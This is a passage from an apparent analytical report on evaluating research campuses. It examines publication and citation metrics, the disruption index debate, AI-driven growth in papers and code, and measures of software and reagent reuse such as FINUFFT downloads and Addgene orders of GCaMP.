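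The addition helps, because those grants had also won a competition. But the ordinary grants included research on particular diseases and on molecules and cells, while the BRAIN awards had to combine behaviour, live brain activity and quantitative methods. The winners of the large team awards may also have been more prominent scientists to begin with. Evaluating a campus involves the same problem, called a selection effect, where a difference comes from whom an institute picks rather than what it does for them. If Janelia's papers averaged 1.7, we couldn't tell whether Janelia had helped its scientists or had hired good ones.

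### AI and the number of papers

Comparisons across years have become harder since AI systems began to write papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field in which conferences publish much of the important work. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, according to its explanation of its new rules. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and limited each author to five, because AI tools now let people make progress on important problems without understanding them. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665 papers. Two other theory conferences grew by 50 and 66 per cent in a year, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tripled to 60,000.

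If STOC accepts about as many papers as before, more submissions won't add much to the number of STOC papers on a scientist's CV. But researchers can post papers on arXiv, a public server, without waiting for a conference to accept them. Contaldi (2026) found that mathematicians posted 8,203 papers there in September 2026, up from 3,945 a year earlier, not counting those also listed under computer science. About two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in authors, and the rest from more papers per author and smaller teams. The number of single-author papers rose especially fast.

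Contaldi attributes the change to AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The evidence is that the change came a few months after companies released such agents in late 2025, and that the rises were largest in subjects where researchers can do all their work at a desk. An AI agent took Contaldi's own paper from the first question to a complete draft in under four hours, work that Contaldi thinks would otherwise have taken at least a week.

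The effect of earlier AI tools is less certain. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who began writing with AI then posted 24 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. Contaldi describes a challenge to this result. The method dates an author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that looks machine-written, and an author who posts several papers in a month has more chances to trigger the detector that month. Adoption would then seem to coincide with high output even if AI had no effect. In Contaldi's data, the number of papers outside computer science grew by about 8 per cent a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to the historical rate, so the early tools probably raised output by less than the higher estimates.

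Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major theory conferences. A doubling of papers may therefore include a real increase in results, but it is much weaker evidence about the people named on them than it once was. Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields are no longer comparable with those from before late 2025.

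AI can also inflate normalised scores, making a campus seem to have improved when its work hasn't changed. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year with an average of 20 citations each, and AI then adds another 1,000 that average two. Even if the original papers receive the same citations as before, the field's average falls to 11, and the normalised score of a paper with 60 citations rises from 3.0 to about 5.5. The top 1 per cent also grows from ten papers to twenty.

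### The disruption index

A citation count doesn't show whether an idea replaced earlier work or extended it. The disruption index is meant to show this by measuring whether later papers that cite a paper also cite its sources. If they cite the paper but not its sources, it may have made those sources unnecessary. If they cite both, it probably added to an existing line of work.

To calculate the index, an evaluator counts three groups of later papers, often those published within five years of the work. F is the number that cite the work but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both the work and at least one source, and R is the number that cite at least one source but not the work. The index is (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R). If F is 40, B is 20 and R is 40, the index is (40 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.2. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and works with higher scores count as more disruptive.

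The formula has some odd consequences. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper scores 0.33 if only three later papers count, two citing it alone and one citing it with its sources. The work in the example scores 0.2, though 60 papers cited it. A single popular source can also lower the score sharply. If the work in the example had also cited a famous paper that 1,900 others cite without citing the work, R would rise from 40 to 1,940 and the score would fall to 0.01.

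Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the disruption index captures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, and not how innovative the paper is in absolute terms. Displacement is reasonable to measure, but a donor could easily misread it. If laboratories that use the latest GCaMP sensor cite only the paper that introduced it, that paper could score highly for displacing the previous version from the same campus. The improvement may be valuable, but few people would call it a break with the past.

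### The dispute over declining disruption

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. The main dispute is about papers with no recorded references. For these papers B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. In the earlier example, if a database lost the work's reference list, the 20 papers that cited both the work and its sources would move into F, the 40 that cited only the sources would drop out of the count, and the score would rise from 0.2 to 60 ÷ 60 = 1.

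*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fault in plotting software hid 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of 1 from the original charts, though the analysis had included them. When the researchers removed these papers, the decline in disruptiveness almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then checked 100 papers that a database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have them. On this account, databases are missing more reference lists for older literature, and the supposed decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

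Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that much of the problem was in their critics' data. Holst and colleagues had relied partly on SciSciNet, a free database, instead of the commercial Web of Science. By Park and colleagues' count, about a fifth of that sample was not research, including obituaries, editorials and 26 books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues then applied their critics' own statistical model to the original data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a drop nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

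*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, while INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that a large decline remains. The critics' title, more cautious than in 2024, stated that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline.

Those who argue that disruption is declining can also cite other studies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies on the question, and the large majority report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, and many of the studies use the same few databases and versions of the same index, so they may share the same faults. The more persuasive studies don't use citations. Some analyze the text of patents, for example, or how quickly new firms displace old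 ones. But one study in the list found no real trend from 1995 to 2015 after adjustments, and another found that AI research had become more disruptive after 2014.

Some decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) raises a separate problem with changing citation habits. As reference lists grow longer, a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of a work's sources by chance, which tends to push the work's score towards zero or below even if the work was just as original. Park and colleagues adjusted for changing habits, so the disagreement is partly about whether they adjusted enough.

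Larrègue and Gingras go further and deny that the index measures innovation at all. They took the data from a 2026 study of scientists' ages and ranked countries by the share of papers with a score above zero. Iraq came first with 57.5 per cent and Nigeria second with 56, while China had 26.9. They suggest that the index may reflect the circumstances of small, poorly funded research systems, or authors replacing international references with local ones. Their ranking is strong evidence against using the index to compare countries. But the high average for Nobel-winning papers suggests that the index captures something about scientific importance, at least for large groups of papers in well-recorded fields.

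A donor would apply the disruption index to far fewer papers than a worldwide study would. Missing references that shift a worldwide average slightly can raise a single paper's score from 0.2 to 1. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) adds that several definitions of the index are equally defensible and may not give similar results. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) reviewed the literature in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* and advised validating the index further before using it to evaluate research. That advice still seems right. At most, a campus might use a high score as a reason to read a paper more closely, after checking that the database has the paper's references.

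### DORA and the Leiden Manifesto

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), a widely cited statement on how to evaluate research, came out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers. Its main demand is that institutions and funders stop judging individual papers or scientists by a journal's reputation, and in particular by its impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers). It also calls on funders to give credit for datasets and software as well as papers, and to consider qualitative evidence of influence. For a campus that hires people to build tools, this second demand may matter more than the first.

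The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, has ten principles. The first is that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it. The manifesto also calls on evaluators to measure an institution against its own mission, to allow for differences between fields, preferably with percentiles, and to judge individual scientists by reading their work. It warns against false precision, so a donor should not prefer a group that scores 1.8 to one that scores 1.7.

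These principles are harder for a research campus to follow than for a university, because without grant panels a donor has to recruit outside scientists and pay them to read the campus's papers. The manifesto also asks evaluators to let the people under review check the data. This takes little effort and catches errors that are hard to see from outside. For example, a scientist whose paper has a perfect disruption score would know immediately whether it had no references.

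## Software citations, mentions, downloads and dependencies

Software is one of the main products of a research campus, and a donor can count its use in four ways. A formal citation is an entry in a paper's reference list that points to a program or to an article about it. A software mention is any place where a paper's text names a program, whether or not the reference list includes it. A download is one delivery of a program's files by a public registry such as PyPI, the main registry for the programming language Python. A dependency is a program that another program needs in order to run, and the programs that need it are its dependents.

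Authors choose which software to cite or mention in a paper, programmers create dependencies when they build on someone else's code, and people or machines add downloads when they install a program. An astronomer who installs a program on two computers, uses it every day for a year and publishes a paper that doesn't name it will add two downloads but no citations, mentions or dependencies.

### Why citations undercount

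Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, summarises several studies of how researchers credit software. In one, Howison and Bullard (2016) examined 90 biology articles and found that only 65 per cent mentioned any software. The articles contained 286 mentions, and between 31 and 43 per cent of these were formal citations. Authors gave some version information in 28 per cent of cases, but Howison and Bullard could obtain the exact version in only 5 per cent. The software's makers were partly at fault, since just 18 per cent of the packages asked users to cite them.

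Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues (2026) report in *Best practices in software citation* that, in larger studies, only 16 to 25 per cent of software mentions come with a formal citation. They add that even these figures are probably too high as a share of actual use, because nobody can find the papers whose authors used a program without naming it. Druskat and colleagues (2024), whose work Mockus also summarises, found that citation practice had not improved since 2015 and that more than half of all mentions now give only the software's name.

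Most formal software citations also point to an article about the program rather than to the program itself. Schindler and colleagues (2023) examined what these citations pointed to, and Mockus reports that 69.6 per cent cited an article about the software while 22.3 per cent cited the software directly. Only about two-thirds of the direct citations identified the code, or roughly 15 of every 100 formal citations. Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers, omitted 22.9 per cent of the direct software references and attached wrong details to about 16 per cent of those it kept, so it would record about 65 of every 100 direct references correctly.

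A citation to an article about a program is evidence that somebody valued the program, and citations may be good enough for a rough count of use. They are worse for deciding who deserves credit. If a campus programmer takes over a program two years after its article came out and maintains it for the next eight, citations to the article will still credit the original authors.

Citations to software are hard to count, even for a popular program. Li, Chen and Yan (2018) studied lme4, a widely used statistics package, and found that authors credited it through more than ten publications and other citable items, in over a hundred inconsistent forms. Counting citations to any one item would capture only about half the total. A campus can reduce the problem by asking users to cite one item in one form, but its program will then seem to be gaining users relative to its rivals just because its citations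 are recorded more consistently.

### How machines find mentions

Searching for mentions should catch informal credit that citations miss. The largest collection is the CZ Software Mentions dataset, which Istrate and colleagues (2022) built for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. *The software space of science* (Wu and Murray, 2026) describes how the dataset works.

Istrate and colleagues trained a language model to recognise software names using SoftCite, a collection of articles in which people had marked the names by hand. They ran the model on 3.8 million open-access papers and 16 million more that publishers supplied. It found 1.12 million different strings that looked like software names. A clustering algorithm grouped the variants of each name, such as "Scikit-learn" and "sklearn", which left 97,600 programs.

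The model's F1 score on SoftCite was 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the model's finds that are correct with the share of true mentions it finds. Results elsewhere look much worse. When Druskat and colleagues checked samples of extracted mentions by hand, 23 to 46 per cent weren't software. One likely reason is that the model was tested on the same kind of articles it had learned from.

Linking a mention to the software's code introduces further errors. The dataset's makers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects with exactly the same name, but many unrelated projects share names. Druskat and colleagues found that 65.4 per cent of the automatic links pointed to the wrong software, and that only 20.5 per cent of the mentions that could have had a link had one. If both rates applied to the same 1,000 such mentions, about 70 would have a correct link.

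Better matching of mentions to code helps only partly. Ecosyste.ms' *Open Source in Research*, a public index that matches mentions in papers to code, covers 373,704 projects and classes 86,022 of them as scientific. It looks for a program's entry in a package registry and follows that to the code. Mockus compared its results with links made directly from the same CZ mentions, and only 30.5 per cent of Ecosyste.ms' pairs of papers and projects appeared in both. The two methods often linked a program to different addresses even when both had identified it in the same paper.

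Researchers who study whole fields can avoid much of the noise by dropping rare names. Wu and Murray cleaned the dataset down to 5,208 programs and then kept the 520 with more than about 990 mentions each. That cut-off suited their purpose of mapping the tools each discipline uses, but it would probably exclude most programs from a research campus.

A campus has a simpler task, because it knows what its programs are called and where their code is. It can search papers for each name and read a random sample of the results. Suppose a search finds 400 papers and an evaluator reads 50 of them. If 35 report using the program, and the other 15 only compare it with something else or refer to a different program with the same name, the estimate is that 280 papers used it. With a sample of 50, the true number is likely between 230 and 330.

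Mentions also vary with how a team presents its program. *Best practices to evaluate the impact of biomedical research software* (2024) surveyed developers of cancer software funded by the US National Cancer Institute and examined their programs' websites and documentation. Programs with fuller documentation, a social media presence and clear contact details tended to have more mentions. Good documentation may have attracted users, or teams with many users may have had more reason to write it.

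### What inflates downloads

Most of a program's downloads can occur without anyone specifically choosing to install it. Suppose a program has 12,000 downloads in a month. Automated tests in several outside projects account for 9,600, and another 1,400 come from people installing another program that depends on it. The remaining 1,000 are direct installations by 150 people, who install it nearly seven times each on average because they use several computers or start every analysis with a clean setup.

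Counting each download as a user would overestimate the number of people who chose the program by a factor of 80. Changes from month to month would also be misleading. If the number of direct users doubled to 300 and they behaved in the same way, total downloads would rise by only 8 per cent, to 13,000. If the outside projects also halved their testing that month, the total would instead fall by almost a third, to 8,200, even though the number of direct users had doubled.

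The other 11,000 downloads are still some evidence of use, since an outside project that tests its code against the program presumably relies on it, as does anyone who installs it as part of something else. But the number of tests mostly reflects how often the outside developers change their code, so one project that changes often can add more downloads than fifty that rarely change.

Filters remove some of the excess downloads. The site PyPI Stats reports Python package downloads with and without known mirrors, which are servers that copy a registry. According to the site, downloads jump on release days, when mirrors fetch the new version. A team that split one release into five could therefore expect about five times as many mirror downloads.

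Filtering out automated tests is harder. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide to PyPI's public records, explains how to count only downloads made with pip, the standard Python installer. In its example, pytest had over 24 million of these in 30 days. Pytest is a tool for testing programs, so automated tests probably made many of those downloads. The filter would not remove them, because tests commonly use pip too. In the invented month, the same filter might keep all 9,600 test downloads.

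### Programs that other programs need

Dependencies are less prone to this sort of accident, because a programmer has to add the program to the list of software their own code requires. An evaluator can count only direct dependents or also include indirect ones, which rely on the program through other software they use.

Brown and colleagues (2024) used dependencies to look for important biomedical software that citations and mentions miss. According to Mockus, they scored each package by its Katz centrality, which counts direct and indirect dependents but gives less weight to more distant ones. If each step away multiplies the weight by 0.1, a package with four direct dependents and no indirect ones scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. A package with three direct dependents, one of which has 20 dependents of its own, scores 3 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.5. The second package ranks higher because more software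 would be affected if it broke.

These scores were almost unrelated to how often papers mentioned a package. Isoband, which calculates contour lines, had no mentions, and vctrs and withr had two each, yet all three were in roughly the top 1 per cent for centrality. GSVA and MAST, which biologists use to analyse gene activity, had between 2,000 and 3,000 mentions but were below the median for centrality.

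This is understandable, since scientists name the program that ran their analysis and rarely look at the software it depends on. A donor who closed down isoband because no paper named it could break a lot of other software. Closing down GSVA because few programs depend on it would be equally mistaken, because scientists run it directly. Dependency counts are therefore better for measuring the use of components, while mentions are better for standalone programs.

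Brown and colleagues covered only about 17 per cent of open-source packages, from three registries. Dependency counts miss the unpublished scripts that scientists write for themselves, where much research use may happen. The counts can also be too high, since a programmer may list a package but use only one trivial function from it, or none.

### Reuse, stars and citations compared

Mockus tested on a larger scale whether dependencies agree with other signs of importance. He linked World of Code, a nearly complete copy of the public history of software projects, to two databases of papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The combined data contain 71.1 million links of eight kinds, including 49.2 million between programs and the programs they depend on. Mockus focused on 18,247 scientific projects, the set that Malviya Thakur and others had used in 2025 to study abandonment. Only 2,025 of them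 (11 per cent) had any dependents.

Mockus compared the numbers of direct dependents and stars for those 2,025 projects. GitHub users star projects to bookmark them, and people often cite star counts as a sign of success. The rank correlation was 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.40), where 1 would mean that projects with more stars always had more dependents and 0 would mean no overall tendency either way. Cloudflare's cryptography library CIRCL had 9,459 dependents and only 150 stars, while the machine-learning library TensorFlow.js had 790 dependents and 25,422 stars. About ten projects were in both the top 50 by stars and the top 50 by dependents.

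Comparing dependents with citations was harder because it required matching papers to programs. Mockus tried two methods. The first matched each program with papers that named its code repository. It worked for 137 programs and gave a correlation of 0.05 (interval −0.11 to 0.20). The second used the permanent identifiers that projects list for themselves, often for an article about the software. It worked for 1,067 programs and gave a correlation of 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19).

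Both estimates are positive and their intervals overlap, so Mockus overstates the difference in describing the correlation as changing sign with the method of pairing and calling this the study's most cautionary finding. A sample of 137 is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.13 from none. When Mockus added links from the CZ dataset, the number of programs that papers named rose from 137 to 441 and the correlation rose to 0.14, which was clearly above zero. Mockus accepts in the same paper that the earlier result came from having too few links.

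The true correlation between citations and dependents may be higher than 0.14. It was 0.35 for 473 programs from the *Journal of Open Source Software*, where each paper describes one program, so there is no doubt about which paper goes with which code. Pairing errors may have lowered the correlation elsewhere, or the journal's programs may be unusual. Even 0.35 is too weak for a donor to use either measure in place of the other.

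All these figures come from incomplete data. Mockus checked the links against 65 papers in which readers had found open-source software, and none of the 65 had a link to the right program. The links came from abstracts, reference lists and article web pages, but authors usually name their software in the methods section. The dependent projects were also of every kind, so most of the 12,864 that need PyTorch, a machine-learning library, may have nothing to do with science.

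The same data can help trace ideas reaching programmers, because some projects cite papers in their own files. The paper on SAMtools, a program for handling DNA sequences, has 53,220 ordinary citations, and 29 of the scientific projects cited it. The paper on nf-core, a shared framework for building biological analyses, has only 2,297 ordinary citations, but 55 projects cited it. Mockus suggests that projects adopt a framework like nf-core as a whole, while scientists run SAMtools within it. With so few projects citing each paper, a campus could read every project that cites one of its papers and see what the programmers took from it.

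### The four counts for FINUFFT

FINUFFT is a software library from the Flatiron Institute that other programs can use to calculate Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies. The usual fast method requires evenly spaced measurements, but FINUFFT can handle the uneven ones that radio telescopes and medical scanners often produce. According to FINUFFT's *Acknowledgments*, Jeremy Magland and Alex Barnett started it in early 2017, and Barnett is its main developer.

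In FINUFFT's *References*, the developers ask users to cite two papers for the standard version and a third for cuFINUFFT, which runs on graphics chips. This makes the citation total hard to interpret. Suppose 100 studies use the standard version, of which 60 cite both papers, 20 cite one and 20 cite neither. The two papers would have 140 citations in total, from 80 studies.

FINUFFT's *Dependent packages, wrappers, users, and citations* lists five papers that cite the library but never used it. Its makers stopped adding to this list because by 2020 there were too many citing papers to check by hand. They also list three projects that use a mathematical formula from FINUFFT without using the whole library. Another group borrowed two of its ideas for a competing program, which ran up to 1.7 times as fast as an older version of FINUFFT. An ordinary citation count would mix all these cases with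 actual users, even though the borrowing shows FINUFFT's ideas spreading without the tool.

A search for mentions of FINUFFT would produce few false matches because the name is unusual, but it would miss people who use the library through other software. For example, Kazu Akiyama reconstructed the 2019 image of a black hole with SMILI, a program that relies on FINUFFT. The search would miss a paper that names only SMILI. FINUFFT's developers list 20 examples of research that uses the library, but they present these as highlights, so the list is a minimum and can't replace a mention count.

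Downloads and dependents are easier to put into numbers.

| What is counted | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of FINUFFT from conda | 783 a week | April 2026 |
| Downloads from conda of a wrapper for FINUFFT | 1,161 a week | undated |
| Downloads of FINUFFT for the language Julia | 127 in 30 days | undated |
| Dependent programs on the makers' list | 20 | 2026 |
| Python packages on an automatic list | 16 | 2025 |
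| Julia packages, direct and indirect | 10 | undated |

Depscope, an outside site, reports downloads from conda, a registry that many scientists use, in its entries *finufft* and *jax-finufft*. The jax-finufft package is a wrapper that lets people call FINUFFT from JAX, a machine-learning tool. It seems to have more downloads than FINUFFT. That would be impossible over the same week if every installation of the wrapper also fetched FINUFFT from conda, so the wrapper probably includes its own copy. If so, a donor who looked only at FINUFFT's entry would miss more than half of the conda downloads that deliver its code.

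The Julia download figures are no more reliable, ranging from 127 to 498 for one program. *FINUFFT*, a page on the statistics site JuliaPkgStats, gives 127 downloads in 30 days. Another page on the site, *finufft_jll*, gives 354 for the same package and 498 for the compiled code that the package installs. The two package counts may differ because the pages come from different months.

The library's makers list 20 dependent packages. At least three come from people at Flatiron or from Barnett's own collaborations, so they shouldn't count as reuse. Most of the others do count, including programs for studying proteins, planets around other stars and the structure of powders. Many other projects use the library without being dependent packages, such as a plasma simulation that ran cuFINUFFT on 6,144 graphics chips.

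A few hundred downloads a week and 20 dependents would be low figures for commercial software. CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide*, from a project that develops measures for open-source software, warns against judging a program by its popularity, because one with few users may be critical to a small field, while a popular one may be easy to replace. The makers' list has some evidence of how much FINUFFT matters to its users. The manual for DISCUS, a program for studying crystals and powders, credits FINUFFT with making a calculation about a hundred times faster. The gain over the best rival library may be smaller, but MRI-NUFFT, which gives access to several such libraries for medical imaging, reports that cuFINUFFT was the fastest by a wide margin.

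### Code written by AI

AI coding tools have made some of these counts much easier to raise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time the year before. Using an earlier year made it less likely that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

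Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or recorded code changes, by about 40 per cent. The increase reached 140 per cent with the addition of agents that write code alongside the developer, and 180 per cent with agents that work alone. The effect shrank at each later stage of production. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code, but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues think people became the bottleneck, because they still have to review the code and decide what to publish.

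Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new products generally rose in four large marketplaces for apps and other software, by very different amounts, but total use of new products in their first three months, measured by downloads or number of ratings, did not. A growing share of new products failed to reach even a modest audience, either because they were poor or because people had not found them yet. These were mostly consumer products, so research software may differ, but a donor should expect the same gap between growth in code and growth in use. A committee that still judged teams by commits could conclude that their productivity had nearly tripled when their releases had risen by 30 per cent and their number of users had not grown.

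AI commits are difficult to distinguish from human ones. Mockus summarises a census by Khosravani and Mockus (2026), which used four detection methods and found 850,157 commits by one agent, Claude Code. Searching only for the agent's official account, as most studies of adoption do, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. In projects that had adopted agents, the agents' share of commits rose from 1.6 to 6.7 per cent within one quarter.

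Mockus found AI commits in only 58 of the 18,247 scientific projects. But the projects with known start dates had all begun by April 2025, and commits that carry no trace of an agent would go undetected, so this count is probably a poor guide to research software today.

Malviya-Thakur and colleagues expect automated installations to make up a growing share of downloads, but they label this as anticipated because nobody has yet measured it. The increase is plausible because an agent may reinstall a program each time it tests its work. In the invented month, if agents doubled the number of automated tests, total downloads would rise from 12,000 to 21,600 without any new users.

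AI could raise or lower dependency counts. If it leads developers to start 50 per cent more projects and they choose components as before, a library that used to gain 20 dependents a year will gain 30, even if nobody uses the ten extra projects. But an agent might also rewrite a small library's main function instead of installing the library. The new code would still build on the library's work, but the project would not be counted as a dependent. Large, well-known libraries are harder to replace in this way, so AI may widen the gap in dependency counts between them and the small specialised programs that a campus tends to make.

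### What the 2026 papers recommend

The October 2026 recommendations are mainly about making software easier to cite. Van-Lane and colleagues, one of whom works at Flatiron, wrote them after a NASA-funded workshop in April. They advise developers to deposit every version of a program in an archive such as Zenodo, which gives each version a permanent identifier, and to include a file with citation instructions that people and machines can read. They also advise authors to list the exact version they used in their references.

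For dependencies, Van-Lane and colleagues suggest citing the packages an author used directly and any underlying ones that played a distinctive part in the results. A separate file can list everything else. This would give some credit to packages like isoband, but only when an author notices them, so counting dependents would still be necessary.

They regard journals as best placed to change citation practice, because editors can refuse a paper until its authors cite their software. A campus can't do that, but it can require its own teams to archive their programs and provide citation files. Like other yes-or-no requirements, this one does little harm if teams work to meet it. The campus should expect citations to rise afterwards, and shouldn't mistake the rise for new users.

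Van-Lane and colleagues also want funders to accept a wider range of evidence, including mentions, downloads and stars. But in their November 2026 review, Malviya-Thakur and colleagues advise against using downloads or stars alone to decide whether to continue, expand or retire a program. They recommend adding evidence about code quality, the health of the software's community and what users say about it. Where possible, evaluators should separate human from automated downloads and report the number of dependents and the names of actual users beside the total. The more cautious advice seems right, given how little FINUFFT's downloads show.

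The review ends with five questions to ask before adopting any measure: what decision it will inform, what property it is meant to represent, what evidence connects the two, what biases it is likely to have and how people might game it, and what other evidence will accompany it. In one worked example, a developer seeking continued funding for a simulation library combines citations, mentions and a count of outside users with the names of three groups that use the library and a short account of one case where it mattered.

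Collecting such evidence takes time, and the developers in the 2024 survey of cancer software said that lack of money and time held them back. A donor that wants this evidence will probably have to pay for it. For FINUFFT, an evaluator could start by asking the makers of SMILI and DISCUS what they would have used instead and how much longer their work would have taken.

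## Reagents, instruments and datasets used by other laboratories

Physical tools tend to leave better records than software because someone has to ship a fluorescent dye or a living fly before another laboratory can use it. GEN's *The untold CRISPR story* reports that Addgene, the repository that distributes Janelia's DNA, ships only to accredited research organisations and checks that each customer works at one. Customers also have to pay, and in 2018 a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into a cell) cost $65. Automated tests can't inflate order counts as they do software download counts, although an order doesn't prove that the laboratory used the material.

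### Five steps of adoption

Adoption is easier to measure as a series of stages. A laboratory requests a tool, tries it, publishes with it, comes to depend on it, and adapts it for its own purposes.

| Step | Where to look | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it | Repository orders, licences | Copies that laboratories give one another |
| Tries it | Surveys, questions sent to the makers | Most failed attempts |
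| Publishes with it | Methods sections of papers | Unpublished work, papers that don't name the tool |
| Depends on it | Repeat orders, papers over several years, surveys | Users who never need to reorder |
| Adapts it | New versions in repositories, published designs | Changes that a laboratory keeps to itself |

A laboratory can skip steps if, for example, it gets a plasmid from the laboratory next door and publishes with it for years without appearing in the order records. A licence to build a microscope gives only permission, so it belongs on the lowest step even if the licensee later builds ten of them.

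Only a small share of the scientists who order a research tool may go on to publish with it. CRISPR, a method of editing DNA, became available through Addgene in 2012 and 2013, and Neil Thompson and Samantha Zyontz matched the laboratories that ordered it with their later papers. Written Description's *Samantha Zyontz on CRISPR adoption* (2018) reports that 1.81 per cent of 164,993 US authors in genetic engineering, or about 3,000, ordered CRISPR tools between 2012 and 2014. On average, 11.3 per cent of those, or about 340, then published with them. Some of the others may have published too late for the study to include them, and some probably tried CRISPR and gave up, but the two groups can't be told apart from their orders.

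In *Running with (CRISPR) Scissors*, Zyontz (2019) found that researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Berkeley were no more likely to order CRISPR tools than similar researchers elsewhere. But those in Cambridge, where scientists had first made CRISPR work in mammalian cells, were more likely to publish papers using it in such cells. Being near people who already knew the method seems to have helped. Papers on diseases whose cells are hard to edit also had a larger share of authors who specialized in CRISPR rather than the disease. A campus should therefore check how many of the papers that use its tools have one of its own scientists as an author. If most do, the tool may be hard to use without its makers, and those papers are weak evidence of reuse.

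Surveys can find people who have tried a tool without publishing. *The Future Is Open* (White, Amarante and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of followers of OpenBehavior, a website that publicises free designs and software for experiments on behaviour. Of the 70 people who replied, 22 had used another laboratory's tool from the site, 16 without changes and six with changes. The other 48 only intended to use one, even though followers of such a site are probably keener on free tools than most scientists. White and colleagues warn that the survey was not a scientific poll.

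Dependence on a tool is the hardest step to observe. Repeat orders for a dye probably mean that a laboratory is using it up, but a laboratory can grow more of a plasmid in bacteria or breed a fly line, so one order of either may supply ten years of experiments. An evaluator can learn more by asking users what they would do if they lost the tool. Some would switch to another within a week, and others would have to abandon a project.

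Adaptation is good evidence because a laboratory has to understand a tool fairly well to change it. One group took a free design for testing which of two drinks a mouse prefers and rebuilt it to measure 16 drinking tubes at once in rats. That group published its version, but many groups do not. In a second survey by White and colleagues, only 32 of 81 respondents shared their code and designs publicly. White and colleagues recommend giving each device a research resource identifier, a permanent code that authors can quote in their methods sections, so that its makers can track both the original and versions adapted from it.

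### What Janelia has sent out

Rubin and O'Shea give figures for several of Janelia's tools as of 2019, and nearly all of them belong on the ladder's lowest step.

| Tool | Figure |
|---|---|
| Fluorescent dyes | Over 5,600 samples, to more than 900 laboratories |
| Fly lines that switch on a gene in chosen cells | 1,500 laboratories |
| Plasmids for use with those flies | Over 2,700 sent |
| GCaMP plasmids | Over 4,800 sent |
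| Microscopes and other instruments | Over 270 licences for research or open hardware |

These figures can't be added, because some count laboratories and others count samples or licences. Even the two counts of laboratories overlap, so the two tools together reached between 1,500 laboratories (if every laboratory that received a dye also received flies) and about 2,400 (if none did).

The same number of orders can also mean different things for different tools. The average dye user received about six samples, which suggests that many came back for more, but a laboratory that ordered six GCaMP plasmids may have wanted six variants for a single experiment. Licence counts exclude some users, since Janelia also gives detailed plans to people who want to build their own instruments. Companies had also started selling four of its microscopes or were preparing to, and a laboratory that buys one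 from a company needs no licence from Janelia.

According to Addgene's *HHMI, Janelia Research Campus*, 29 Janelia scientists had deposited 778 reagents by February 2026. Laboratories had requested these reagents 68,254 times, and Addgene had shipped them to 64 countries.

The plasmid figures from 2019 add up to about 7,500 and cover only GCaMP and the plasmids for flies, while the 2026 figure covers everything Janelia has deposited. The ninefold difference between them therefore doesn't show donors how much demand has grown. To measure growth, Janelia would need the 2019 total for all its reagents or the 2026 total for GCaMP alone.

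Readers also cannot work out the number of laboratories from the number of requests. The 68,254 requests could have come from 5,000 laboratories that ordered about 14 items each, or from 20,000 that ordered three or four. Customers agree to use what they order only for teaching and academic research, so the total also leaves out most commercial use, which would appear in Janelia's licences.

Janelia's *Open Science* lists separate outlets for DNA, flies, zebrafish, mice, data and software, so a laboratory that uses four of them appears in four sets of records. Janelia could count the different laboratories it has reached by asking each outlet for the names of those it has supplied and matching them. Thompson and Zyontz have already shown that this is possible with Addgene's records. The next step would be to search for the laboratories' papers.

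### Who gets the credit for GCaMP

Use of GCaMP is easier to establish than Janelia's share of the credit. In a 2025 catalogue, Janelia advertises GCaMP6 and jGCaMP7 as proven in over 6,000 published studies. The catalogue is meant to attract licensees and doesn't explain how the studies were counted, but the number is plausible. A 2025 review, *Regulatory Action of Calcium and Calcium Channels in Pain Pathways*, describes GCaMPs as the most widely used calcium probes in living animals.

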